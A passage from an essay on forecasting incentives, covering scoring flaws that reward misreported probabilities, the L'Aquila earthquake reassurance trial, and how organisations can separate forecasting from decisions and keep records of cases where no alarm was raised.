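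Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding the prize by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. If the number of tickets is a linear function of a proper score and the total is fixed in advance, forecasters have the best chance of winning when they report what they believe. They have little reason to work hard if better scores earn only a few extra tickets, but heavily favouring the leaders brings back the incentive to misreport.

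They also found a flaw in how some platforms averaged scores over time. If a question closes early because the event has happened, the early forecasts determine the whole score. If the event doesn't happen, they count for only a small part of it. In their example, a question runs for a year unless the event happens first. A forecaster who believes the event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. Questions about catastrophes often have this form. Platforms can fix the flaw by weighting each forecast by its share of the originally planned period, even if the question closes early.

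Contests can also discourage people from sharing evidence. One of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was "better for me not to share".

### Official reassurance in L'Aquila

The trial over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake was about officials reassuring residents, not about failing to predict the earthquake. Small tremors had worried residents for months, and a local technician had been predicting a large earthquake. On March 31, six days before the earthquake, Italy's civil protection agency called a meeting of experts in the city, partly to calm people. Before the meeting, the agency's deputy head told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, reasoning that seismologists do not accept.

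Prosecutors argued that some of the victims would otherwise have followed local custom and spent the night outdoors after the evening's tremors. Seven people were convicted and sentenced to six years in prison, but in 2014 an appeal court cleared the scientists and cut the deputy head's sentence to two years. The Supreme Court upheld both decisions.

Evacuating a city is very expensive and disruptive, and a small rise in the probability of an earthquake may not have justified it. Sleeping in a car for one night is a minor inconvenience, so a much lower probability would justify it. "No danger" was a poor answer for residents making that choice, even if officials were right not to evacuate. Officials could have given a probability and said how uncertain it was, which would have let residents decide for themselves.

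### Who forecasts, who decides and who keeps the records

In L'Aquila, an official whose agency wanted calm also spoke for the scientists. If the scientists had spoken for themselves, they could have stated the risk and left the agency to defend its response. Separating these roles works less well inside a company, where the forecaster's pay and career may depend on the same launch as the decision-maker's. It also doesn't help when a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, because even an independent forecaster then looks wrong.

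Publishing the probability together with the threshold lets outsiders see whether no warning was issued because the estimated risk was low or because the tolerance for risk was high. It also makes explicit how many false alarms people are expected to accept, an assumption that a yes-or-no warning rests on but leaves unstated. But a forecaster who knows the threshold in advance can tell exactly how far to shade a forecast to change the decision. Boutilier shows that the expert doesn't need to know the decision rule beforehand, as long as they can check the decision afterwards. An organisation could therefore collect the forecast first and then publish both figures.

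Outside scoring helps most when insiders share an interest in the result. The scorer needs access to the forecasts and the right to publish an unwelcome verdict. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report met these conditions only partly, because Anthropic could have vetoed it.

All of these depend on records of cases where nobody raised an alarm. Organisations keep files on the cases they acted on, so false alarms are easier to find later than misses. For each case near the threshold, the record should include the forecast assuming no response, the threshold at the time, who made the decision, and what anyone did afterwards. A developer may decide against raising an alarm but quietly restrict a user or patch a system. If nobody records that action and it prevents a disaster, the absence of harm will later look like proof that no alarm was needed.
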